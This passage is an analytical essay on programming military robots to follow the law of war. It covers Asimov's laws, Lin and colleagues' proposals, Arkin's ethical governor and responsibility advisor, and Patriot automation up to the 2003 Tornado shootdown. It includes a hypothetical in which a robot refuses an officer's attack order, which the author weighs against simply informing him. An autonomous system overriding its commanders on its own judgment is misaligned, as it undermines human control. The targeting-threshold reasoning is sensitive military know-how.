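Clarke's version would give an army something like a chain of command among its robots, but the army could not use them as weapons. The ban on injuring humans is near the top of the list, above a combat robot's programmed duty to fight. Lin and colleagues therefore concluded that Asimov's laws would be "simply inapplicable to the military context" even if someone fixed all their other faults. The World Economic Forum (2017) later called the First Law "hugely problematic" for armed robots on a battlefield for the same reason.

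An army could keep Asimov's First Law and change the definition of a human being. Clarke points out that a robot needs some description of humans, which its makers could base on skin colour, height or accent. A state could use a description that excluded enemy soldiers. Its robots could then kill them in battle, but could also kill those who had surrendered, because Asimov's laws would not protect anyone outside that description. Under the law of war, an attacker may kill enemy soldiers at some times but must protect them at others.

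### The law of war as a stand-in for morality

In the long run, Lin and colleagues wanted a robot that had some fixed rules and learned a character modelled on the virtues of a good soldier. They judged that nobody could build one yet. In the meantime they proposed programming robots with the law of war and the rules of engagement, as a proxy for "a full-fledged morality".

Making robots follow the laws of war and rules of engagement has practical attractions. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is right, but an American military robot would have to follow the American military's code whatever they decided. Its engineers could also treat legality as a reasonable approximation to morality, and so avoid arguing about when a legal act is immoral. The robot would have a narrow job, such as patrolling a border, so it would not need principles for situations outside that job. Governments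 had also already codified the rules, which Lin and colleagues expected to make programming easier, "in theory".

A written rule can still be impossible to compute. Lin and colleagues ask whether the duty to minimise civilian harm rules out an attack that would kill more civilians than combatants, or one that would kill half as many civilians as combatants. They also ask whether killing one high-ranking combatant could justify five civilian deaths or $10 million of unnecessary damage. A robot may need exact numbers to comply, but they could not point to any.

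Lin and colleagues had also criticised rule-based ethics because no finite list of rules covers every situation. The law of war is also a finite list. Human soldiers manage with it, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, because they use their judgment where the rules run out. A robot needs a substitute for morality because it lacks that judgment, so it would do worst in situations that the rule-writers did not foresee.

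Lin and colleagues' summary of the law is easier to program than the law itself. They define proportionality as using no more force than the military goal requires, and they can easily imagine robots doing this at least as well as people. But the proportionality rule in Additional Protocol I is about harm to civilians. Lin and colleagues do consider civilian deaths when they explain double effect, the doctrine that an act may be permissible even if it causes harm that the person foresees but does not intend. In their example, however, they weigh the deaths against winning. A commander who may count victory in the whole war can justify almost any attack, whereas the treaty lets him count only the concrete and direct advantage he expects from the attack he is planning.

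Lin and colleagues saw "no special ethical concerns" with rules of engagement, provided that the rules stay within the law of war. That seems too quick, because rules can raise an ethical question even when nobody who follows them makes an unlawful attack. A peacekeeping force may lawfully be allowed to fire only in self-defence, and its troops, or robots with the same rules, may then have to let a militia kill the people of a village.

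Lin and colleagues expected robots to respond better than people to orders that broke the law of war. They wrote that a properly programmed robot would refuse "immoral orders", whereas human soldiers are trained to follow every order. American military law, however, obliges soldiers to obey only lawful orders, and a soldier cannot defend himself by citing an order that any ordinary person would have known to be illegal. Soldiers do sometimes carry out such orders from fear or habit, so robots could still be an improvement.

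A robot would probably fail to detect the illegal rule that Lin and colleagues give as an example. Troops see attacks coming from a country with which the United States is not formally at war, and their rules of engagement let them strike across the border even though nobody is attacking them. Lin and colleagues think this arguably violates the requirement of self-defence, which belongs to the law on when a state may use force, not the rules on how to fight. A gunman across the border could meet every condition for a lawful target, and a robot that checked only those conditions would fire. To hold fire, it would need information on where the border ran and what the two governments had agreed.

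In another example from Lin and colleagues, an officer orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors can see through walls and detect many children inside. It refuses the order because it has been instructed to minimise civilian casualties. Lin and colleagues leave open whether the army should defer to the robot or the officer, and who would be responsible for what followed. They also worry that human soldiers might claim more freedom to refuse orders if robots could refuse them.

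Under the law of war, the children's presence doesn't automatically make the attack illegal, but it weighs heavily in the proportionality assessment, and an officer who learns of it has to reconsider. So the most useful thing the robot can do is tell him. Refusal matters if the robot cannot reach him or if he ignores what it reports. Even then, refusal protects the children only as long as the army wants it to, because the army can remove it in a software update and may well want to. Clarke cites Algis Budrys's 1954 science-fiction story "First to Serve", in which the Department of Defense suppresses a project to build the perfect robot soldier, partly because such robots would not put up with their commanders' foolish decisions.

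### Comparing the two sets of rules

Without the clause about inaction, Asimov's First Law has a very simple form:

*If x is human, do not harm x.*

The rule for attacking a person under the law of war is longer:

*Attack x only if x is a combatant or is taking a direct part in hostilities, and x is not hors de combat, and x has no special protection, and the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and the attacker has taken feasible precautions.*

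Medics and chaplains are among those who have special protection. Asimov's law refers to only one class of people, while the legal rule has five conditions that must all be met at the same time.

A robot could more easily recognise the people protected by Asimov's law than those protected by the laws of war. Ordinary technology can find human figures in a camera image, but telling a fighter from a farmer is much harder, since they may have the same build and clothes, and in some places both carry rifles. Lin and colleagues mention a proposal to avoid the problem by using combat robots only in "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. The robot would then only have to determine its location. But some people are too old or ill to flee, and Article 50 presumes that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

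Asimov's laws lose much of their advantage when a robot has to work out what counts as harm. Clarke describes one of Asimov's stories in which a mind-reading robot lies to people because the truth would hurt their feelings. In another, a robot knocks the breath out of a small girl as it snatches her from the path of a tractor, and has to judge that this is the lesser injury. A robot may also have to choose between a probable minor injury to one person and an improbable serious injury to another, and Clarke found the stories inconsistent about how it should choose.

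The inaction clause in Asimov's First Law greatly increases the computation required. To comply fully, the robot would have to consider everything it could do at a given moment, including nothing, and predict what would happen to every person it might affect. Asimov's law sets no limit on these predictions. The corresponding questions in the law of war arise only when someone is considering an attack, and the proportionality test covers only the civilian harm expected from that attack, some of which it permits. Asimov's law does avoid weighing civilian lives against military advantage, because it ignores military advantage.

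Requiring all five conditions makes the robot more cautious than requiring only one, because each added condition makes it reject more lawful attacks and carry out fewer unlawful ones. Suppose it judges each condition correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent. It will approve a lawful attack only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵), because a single mistaken "no" is enough to stop the attack. If an attack is unlawful on exactly one ground, the robot approves it only if it misses that ground and gets the other four right, which happens about 4 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁴).

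A 4 percent error rate would still be too high in a town. If the robot assessed 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters, and each civilian met every condition for attack except taking part in the fighting, it would approve attacks on about 8 fighters and 40 civilians. The errors would probably not be independent either, since one blurred image could cause errors in several checks at once.

The legal rule is harder to apply than Asimov's law when a robot is deciding whether to shoot somebody, but Asimov's law is harder to apply to everything else the robot does, because it covers every action and every failure to act.

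### Holding fire

The law of war also gives programmers a safe default when the robot is unsure. A robot that never fires breaks none of the five conditions, so its designers can have it hold fire whenever any check is doubtful. Asimov's First Law has no such default, because a robot that does nothing may be allowing someone to come to harm. Removing the clause about inaction would make inaction a safe default, but the robot could then ignore the man under the falling weight.

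The law of war requires more than holding fire. After a battle the parties must search for and collect the wounded, and an occupying army must try to keep order. A robot that stood still would do neither, but these duties hardly ever require anyone to shoot.

Lin and colleagues call a tendency to hold fire "a major safeguard against accidental fatalities". They describe a girl who chases a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists. A frightened soldier might shoot her, but a robot would not overreact out of fear. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, had suggested leaving self-preservation out of military robots so that they would hold fire more readily.

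Lin and colleagues doubted that armies could afford robots that never defended themselves, because the robots they had in mind cost between $100,000 and several million dollars each. An enemy could also trap such a robot and recover it intact, then study it or reprogram it to attack its former owners. Tanks and aircraft, by contrast, usually suffer heavy damage before anyone captures them. Lin and colleagues thought that some compromise between restraint and self-protection might be necessary, but did not say what it should be. The interim measures they listed for further study included leaving out self-defence and giving robots only non-lethal weapons until they had proved reliable.

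A commander who posts an armed robot at a bridge wants it to stop the enemy from crossing. If the robot's default is to hold fire whenever the evidence is doubtful, enemy soldiers will learn to create doubt, for example by hiding their rifles under blankets, and walk across. The commander will then want the robot to fire on weaker evidence.

If a robot holds fire when soldiers on its own side are in danger, some of them may die. Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the probability that an approaching man is about to attack, *W* the harm of killing him if he is harmless, and *M* the harm of sparing him if he is not. Firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W* and holding fire has an expected harm of *pM*, so firing does less expected harm once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *M*). If the robot is alone and only equipment is at risk, its designers might set *M* at a twentieth of *W*, and the threshold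 would be about 95 percent. If six soldiers are sheltering behind it, they might set *M* at three times *W*, which would lower the threshold to 25 percent and lead the robot to shoot some men who were probably harmless.

The presumption of civilian status in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I should prevent the robot from firing on a man who is 75 percent likely to be harmless, because that is plainly a case of doubt. The law of war therefore requires a minimum confidence that a man is hostile, however many soldiers are at risk, but the commander must still defend his unit. If the designers set the minimum at 80 percent, the robot will sometimes hold fire on a man it rated 70 percent likely to be hostile, and he will kill the soldiers behind it. Nothing in the Protocol or the rules of engagement would show that 80 percent was wrong.

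## Arkin's ethical governor and the laws of war as software constraints

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, put a threshold of this kind into working software. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 for three years' work, far less than any of his earlier defence grants. He told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it had been "a hard sell". His final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), described part of the work as an artificial "conscience" for robots, with limits taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement.

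Arkin's main product was the ethical governor, which he built with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that picks the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it is active only when a proposed action could kill. If the action belongs to the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with a null response and the robot does not fire.

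### From a proposed attack to permission to fire

Suppose a drone's control software proposes to attack a truck. The governor's evidence generator combines the proposal with data from the sensors, the mission map and any outside intelligence, and turns them into true-or-false statements, such as that the truck is inside a kill zone or close to a hospital. The governor keeps these statements in a shared store called a blackboard and recomputes them each time it receives a proposal, so it can block an attack that it would have allowed a minute earlier.

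One of the statements is that the robot has identified the target well enough. The perception system assigns each target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a certainty λ. Before the mission, planners set a threshold τ for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot is not allowed to attack, but it can try to raise λ, for instance by moving closer.

The governor then fetches its rules from two databases. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that come from the law of war. They apply on every mission, and changing them requires "two-key" permission, so no one can do it alone. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which may include both prohibitions and obligations to fire. Headquarters can therefore replace the mission's rules without changing the law-of-war prohibitions.

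Each rule is a small record. It specifies whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from and whether it is active, and describes it in plain English for the operator. The part that the software uses is a logical formula. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for example, has this form:

*TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark*

("Discriminated" here means identified with enough certainty.) If both statements are true, the prohibition applies. A program called the constraint interpreter first tests all the active prohibitions, and any one that applies stops the attack. If none applies, it tests the obligations, and at least one of them must apply. If the attack fails either test, the interpreter signals the lethality permitter, the gate between the control software and the weapons, to block the shot. The robot continues its mission, and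 the governor reports to the planning software which rule blocked the shot.

When both tests succeed, the governor still has to find an acceptable way to make the attack. The whole procedure comes to this:

*Fire only if λ is at least τ, and no prohibition applies, and at least one obligation applies, and some weapon and release point keep the expected harm within the limit.*

The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. This step assumes that friendly forces are nearby.

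### Why permission is not enough

The obligation test is the most unusual part of the design. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan wrote in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that "permissibility alone is inadequate". They wanted the robot to take only lethal actions that the mission required. If a commander wrote no obligations, the robot could never fire.

The test matters because, in the demonstrations, the control software proposed attacking every enemy target the robot had identified. With prohibitions alone, the governor would have allowed every attack that was lawful and that it could carry out acceptably, including ones no commander wanted.

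Suppose planners have set the threshold for identifying combatants at 0.95, and a drone sees a man with a rifle on a mountain track inside its kill zone. The perception system rates him 0.90 likely to be a combatant, which is below the threshold, so the governor blocks the attack regardless of any other facts about him. The drone then circles for a better view, and the rating rises to 0.97, which passes the threshold.

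But the man is now standing beside a shrine that the mission map lists as a cultural landmark. This meets both conditions of the cultural-property prohibition, so the governor blocks the shot. Once the man has walked well past the shrine, no prohibition applies. The governor still blocks the attack, for the third time, because the only obligation in short-term memory is to engage enemy convoys, and one man on foot is not a convoy.

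If the commander had also written an obligation to engage enemy fighters on that track, that obligation would now apply, and the governor would start searching for a weapon and a place to release it.

How much the obligation test restrains the robot depends on how the commander words the order. An order to engage every enemy soldier in the kill zone would cover nearly everyone who had passed the earlier tests, so the robot would again shoot almost anyone it lawfully could.

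In this example, once a target passes the threshold, the interpreter receives only "true", so it treats a man rated 0.951 like one rated 0.999. If the ratings are accurate, about three in every hundred men rated 0.97 are not combatants, and the ratings may be much less accurate among people who are mostly civilians. The governor does not include this risk in its estimate of civilian harm.

### Choosing the weapon and the release point

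For this last stage Arkin and his collaborators drew on the philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argued that double effect, the doctrine about unintended harm that Lin and colleagues had used, excused attackers too easily, since anyone can avoid intending a death. His principle of double intention requires the attacker to aim at the military target and also to try to reduce the foreseen harm to civilians, even at some risk to himself. One of his examples is of British soldiers clearing cellars with grenades in the First World War. They shouted down first in case civilians were inside, although a German hiding there could then have shot them.

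The governor implements the second intention as a search. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would work. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, then chooses the one with the least estimated "carnage", the programmers' term for casualties and damage to buildings. If even the least carnage is too much for a target of this importance, the governor searches again with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

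The governor uses a table to limit collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. At level 1 it accepts no collateral damage, at level 2 low damage, at levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and at level 5 high damage. The programmers made up these limits for the demonstration, without using any army's casualty estimates. The table has no category above "high", so the governor would never stop an attack on a level 5 target, however many civilians were going to die. A real system would need a further limit, because the law of war requires proportionality however valuable the target is.

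The weapons data were hypothetical too. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb had a 90 percent chance of success and could kill civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance of success and could kill civilians within 20 feet. The chain gun had a 2 percent chance and a radius of 1 foot.

As written, the search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position, which is a weakness. A bomb that would probably kill a few civilians can pass at level 2, and the governor then never evaluates a missile that might harm none. This is hard to reconcile with the precautions in Article 57. Walzer would also have attackers give up some chance of success to spare civilians, but the governor does so only when the table requires it.

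### Two simulated attacks

The programmers tested the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator, and described two scenarios in detail. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a hunter-killer mission over an area with two kill zones. The area had no known high-priority targets, so the programmers set military necessity at 2.

In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin and colleagues based it on a September 2006 Associated Press report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The control software proposed an attack. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the lethality permitter blocked the shot.

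In the second, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and a mission rule required the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor then searched for a position from which to drop a GBU-12. It rejected positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and chose one that spared both but might kill the people in the taxi. Every release position carried that risk, and level 2 allowed low collateral damage.

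By the programmers' own figures, the drone could have fired its four Hellfires instead. If each had an independent 20 percent chance of stopping the convoy, all four together had a chance of about 59 percent (1 − 0.8⁴), and nobody in a taxi more than 20 feet away would have been in danger. A commander might still prefer the bomb's 90 percent chance, but the governor never weighed military success against civilian lives, which is the trade Walzer's principle is about.

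Both runs show that the software applied its rules as intended, but they left out the hardest parts of the task. The drone, its weapons and its targets were all simulated, and the simulator supplied targets that the drone had already identified with confidence. Neither scenario included an uncertain identification, an enemy trying to deceive the sensors, or a soldier who surrendered halfway through an attack. Neither included a lawful target that the drone had no obligation to attack, so the runs didn't show the obligation test preventing an attack. Nobody compared the governor's decisions with those of human pilots in the same scenarios.

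### Whether robots could outdo soldiers

Arkin argued for building such machines even if they were imperfect. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he wrote that he was convinced they could "perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing". He gave six reasons. Robots need not protect themselves when they are unsure of a target, and they may come to have better sensors than human eyes. They can lack the fear and anger that cloud judgment. They need not explain away evidence that contradicts their expectations, as people under stress tend to do. They can combine information from many sources faster. Working beside soldiers, they could also report crimes, and their presence alone might prevent some.

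Several of these advantages do not require the robot to choose its own targets. A soldier steering the machine from a bunker can also wait without endangering himself. He can use the same sensors, and an unarmed robot could record his squad's behaviour just as well. The argument for autonomy itself rests mainly on speed and the absence of emotion. But Arkin pointed out that remote control has not prevented abuses, citing cases in which investigators blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan.

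For a human baseline he used the Army survey that Lin and colleagues had also cited. In late summer 2006 a mental-health team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. Besides the tenth who admitted mistreating non-combatants, Arkin quoted these results:

| Statement | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
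| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent of the whole group thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and just under 10 percent reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to get the mission done. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41 percent of the soldiers and 44 percent of the marines would have allowed torture to save a fellow service member.

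These figures are bad, but they don't describe American troops in general. *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct* (Jelinek, 2007) reported that officials had picked the units with the most exposure to combat. Much of the survey also concerned attitudes, and *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007) quoted the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, as telling reporters that the troops had not acted on such thoughts. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth who reported mistreating somebody or damaging property unnecessarily.

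A bigger problem with using the survey as a baseline for Arkin's robots is that it did not measure how often soldiers shoot people whom the law protects, which is the relevant comparison. It defined mistreatment as stealing from non-combatants, hitting or kicking them, or damaging their property unnecessarily. A drone does none of these things, but a robot might still shoot more civilians by mistake than a tired infantryman would.

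Soldiers' conduct, the baseline against which robots are judged, can also improve. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, assessed a programme in which officers led their own troops through 60 to 90 minutes of discussion, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. A survey team questioned 397 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq before the training and 421 about three months after it. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 percent. However, the soldiers were reporting on themselves after their officers had told them which answers were right, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

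Arkin also cited S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15 percent of the American infantrymen he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in a given action. Historians have since cast serious doubt on the figure. If it is roughly right, it complicates the comparison between soldiers and robots, because reluctance to kill makes soldiers less effective but also spares some people they would have been wrong to shoot. A robot has no such reluctance, so only its rules would keep it from shooting those people.

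Arkin conducted an online survey for the first half of his Army project. He reported that 56 percent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, 66 percent wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 69 percent thought that robots would make wars easier to start. The typical respondent was a young man with a positive attitude to robots, so a sample of the general public might well have been more hostile.

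### Whether the law fits into true and false statements

Arkin's claim was a forecast that depended on robots being able to tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war, which he and his collaborators called "a major assumption" in their account of the governor. They built software to act on target identifications once someone else had found a way to provide them. In 2010 Arkin still listed better recognition of combatants among the "daunting problems remaining", along with turning the law into a form that machines could reason with.

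The governor relies heavily on sensors to tell combatants from non-combatants, which is still an unsolved problem. An engineer can reasonably take one part of a problem at a time, but a rule that forbids attacking non-combatants has no effect when the sensors have wrongly labelled a man a combatant. The governor would catch a plan that looks lawful but breaks a known rule, such as dropping a bomb too close to a hospital on the map. It would not catch a false label, because it has no other information about the man to check the label against.

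Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, opposed the whole idea. Lucas (2013) cited Arkin's article alongside Sharkey's "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting", which appeared in the same journal volume.

Park's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a summary of Arkin's 2009 book on the governor, includes critical comments by two law professors. Philip Alston praised the book but thought that reducing the laws of war to "programmable formulae" was far more problematic than Arkin suggested. Sarah Knuckey found Arkin attentive to the difficulty but possibly too optimistic, given that lawyers had spent a decade arguing about what distinction and direct participation in hostilities mean. If lawyers cannot agree on when a civilian is taking a direct part, a programmer who writes *TargetIsParticipating* has to choose a definition without any authority to do so.

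Arkin replied that the rules he needed were often clear enough. He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". His task was also narrower than a judge's, because the robot can hold fire in any disputed case rather than settle it, and its designers can pick the strictest reading of each term.

The law of war forbids attacks on cultural property, but enemy soldiers who gather in a cemetery are still combatants, and an ordinary cemetery may not count as cultural property. The governor's formula protects everyone near a landmark, which makes it stricter than the law it is supposed to encode. The programmers did not extend this protection to enemy troops near the hospital. The governor allowed an attack on the convoy close to it as long as the bomb did not damage the building.

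Both choices may be defensible, and neither made the robot more dangerous than the law allows. But the difference came from how someone wrote two formulas, and an operator who read only the plain-English description of each rule would not have noticed it. "Proximity" also needs a distance in metres, which no treaty specifies. The strict reading can also do harm, since an enemy who learns the formula can park next to a monument and shell a town from there.

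Arkin himself listed much the same difficulties in a paper published by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). He noted that ethical rules are usually abstract, that their terms mean different things in different contexts, that the action they call for can be vague, and that they often conflict. The governor handles conflicts with a simple rule that any prohibition overrides any obligation. This works for a decision to shoot, but it doesn't help when two duties to protect people conflict.

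### Who answers for a mistake

A robot could kill a family even if all its rules were right. In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and that nobody can fairly be held responsible when the weapon is fully autonomous. The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the system could fail. The commander could not control the robot after releasing it. The machine cannot be punished in any meaningful sense. If armies blamed the commander anyway, Sparrow thought, this would be unjust to both him and the dead. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

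Arkin and colleagues replied that armed forces already use weapons that kill with some autonomy, including cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun that defends ships, and that few people consider these unethical on the grounds that no one can be blamed. They also argued that it can be made clear in advance who is responsible if the robot will not start until a person has accepted responsibility. They built a second program, the responsibility advisor, for this purpose.

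Before a mission, the operator enters his name, military identity number and the date of his last training, and the program checks them. He picks a mission that his commander has approved. Then, one at a time and in plain language, the program shows him the mission's obligations to fire, and he must accept each one. After each, it shows him relevant past cases from the news. Next it shows any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

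Arkin and colleagues would also hold the people who write the rules of engagement responsible for those rules, and the engineers who translate them into code responsible for the translation. They noted that badly worded rules have contributed to needless deaths among human soldiers too.

A separate mechanism lets the operator overrule the governor. The operator can stop an attack at once from his console. To make the robot fire when the governor has refused, two people must authorise it separately, after the operator has seen each rule he may be breaking. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. The machine no longer counts as autonomous, and the operators take full responsibility for what it does. Arkin and colleagues allowed such overrides because Walzer thought that a leader might have to break the laws of war when catastrophe was imminent.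 They also suggested that it might be wiser to leave the option out, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing".

The logic they chose for overrides contains a trap. It combines the governor's decision and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", so that an override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor | Operator overrides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon stays locked |
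| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Weapon stays locked |

An operator might override an attack that the governor has approved because he sees a child. If the governor then detects the child too and withdraws its approval, the system moves from the last row of the table to the second, and the operator's attempt to stop the attack unlocks the weapon. The two-key rule should prevent this, but only if the software keeps track of which kind of override the operator meant. Two separate controls, one that can only stop an attack and one that can only permit it, would be safer.

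The advisor has had less testing than the governor. One experimenter played an untrained user and went through two missions. The first was the Taliban funeral. The second re-enacted helicopter footage in which a pilot was told to kill a wounded man after the crew had already shot his two companions. In both cases the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues planned experiments on whether people who used the advisor would comply with the law better than people who did not. It might not help, because users could click through its messages without reading them, as people often do with software licences.

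Even a careful operator's signature answers only part of Sparrow's objection. It identifies someone who agreed to take the blame, but Sparrow asked whether blaming him would be fair, and that depends on what he could have known. A gunner cannot steer an artillery shell after firing it, but it is fair to hold him responsible if he knew roughly how far shells stray and fired at a target next to a school. An operator is in a similar position if he knows how often his robot misidentifies people in the kind of terrain and crowds where he is using it. If nobody has measured the error rate, he cannot judge the risk he is signing for, and more of the blame belongs to whoever gave him the robot.

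The philosopher Andreas Matthias had described the same gap in 2004 for machines that learn. If a machine's behaviour changes with experience, its operator cannot predict what it will do and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias accepted that people can inspect and correct a system that stores its facts and rules as symbols. Arkin and colleagues relied on this by writing their governor's rules as readable formulas. Another component, the ethical adaptor, can change the rules in response to past behaviour, but not during a mission, and the operator must learn of the changes before the next one.

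The reply covers the governor's rules but not the perception it relies on. Software that recognises people and vehicles today usually learns from examples, and nobody can extract its reasons as formulas. If such software supplied the governor's certainty values, λ, the gap would reappear in those values.

Peter Asaro, another philosopher of technology, also worried about losing track of responsibility. Arkin and colleagues welcomed his more practical conclusion that legal liability would eventually force roboticists to build ethical systems. They also accepted his point that a robot that reproduces an existing policy enforces that policy's particular morality, because the morality they meant to enforce came from international conventions.

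### Ethical software after the governor

Most of the later systems that Arkin reviewed for UNODA came from outside the Georgia Tech laboratory, and few concerned killing. The closest military counterpart to the governor came from the US Naval Postgraduate School, where Don Brutzman and colleagues wrote constraints for unmanned submarines. Their software checks a mission plan before departure and then monitors for violations during the mission. They tested it on searches in which the submarine had to stay out of forbidden areas. Formal rules suit this task much better than they suit identifying people, because it is clear whether a submarine has crossed a boundary on a chart.

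In Britain, Louise Dennis and colleagues used formal verification, a way of proving mathematically that a program has a given property, to check whether software will follow its rules in every situation. The governor's simulations could only test the situations somebody tried. Their example was a civilian drone that has to follow the rules of the air when it runs low on fuel or another aircraft behaves erratically. The proof shows that the program will always choose the most ethical plan available, given its information about the world. It cannot show that this information is correct, so applying the method to the governor would guarantee its reasoning but not its perception.

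At Bristol, Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield added an ethical layer to the controllers of two small humanoid robots. The layer predicted the results of each possible action and judged them by a version of Asimov's laws. Arkin's governor, by contrast, works mainly from fixed prohibitions and predicts consequences only when it chooses a weapon. Judging every action by its consequences is manageable for two robots in a laboratory, but much harder when a robot must forecast what a frightened crowd will do.

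Sean Welsh used deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, to extend the governor to new situations. Arkin's own group adapted it for health care, designing a version in which a small humanoid robot intervenes when the relationship between a patient with early Parkinson's disease and a caregiver starts to go wrong. Its rules come from manuals for occupational therapists. A wrong intervention causes an awkward moment, so engineers can find out how often such mistakes happen, which is difficult to do with a weapon.

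Arkin wrote in 2017 that use of this technology in battle was "likely a decade or two away". He had never learned whether the Pentagon wanted the governor. He told Communications of the ACM that after handing in a project like this, you get "little or no feedback".

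## Patriot batteries and the Korean border sentry gun

Arkin tested his governor only in simulation, but by then the US Army had been using software to help apply rules of engagement for more than twenty years. Its Patriot air-defence system, in service since January 1984, shoots down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a control station where a small crew watches radar tracks on screens. Patriot's maker, Raytheon, has said the system has "automated operations" that a person can override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

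Patriot's software does not have to recognise a combatant. It labels each track friendly, hostile or unknown, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list what it uses to do so: the track's location, speed and electronic emissions, and its response to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends out this radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically with a code. To identify incoming missiles, the software also compares the object's flight path with stored criteria. Simplified, the rule for a missile is this:

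*Treat the track as an attacking missile if it flies like one and does not answer the IFF signal.*

Both conditions are proxies for what the crew needs to know, which is whether an enemy launched the object. A sensor can measure them, and they usually go together with being an enemy missile. They can work very well where few other objects in the sky fly like missiles. A missile also has no crew and cannot surrender, so most of the questions that troubled Arkin's critics don't arise. The Congressional Research Service observed that most defensive systems attract little ethical concern, because people narrowly specify what the systems may attack, where and when.

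### What the crew could veto

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, but a crew member must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires at any threat that meets its criteria unless somebody halts the engagement. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when almost anything on its radar would have been a warhead and a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote that its automatic mode gave operators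 few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it.

At first, the Army told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley thought the Army had far too much confidence in the system after the war. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

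### The Tornado

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. Both crew members died instantly.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, describes what the Patriot crew saw. They were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The track met all the classification criteria, and their rules of engagement let them fire at such missiles in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched.

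The flight-path criteria were much too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been far tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

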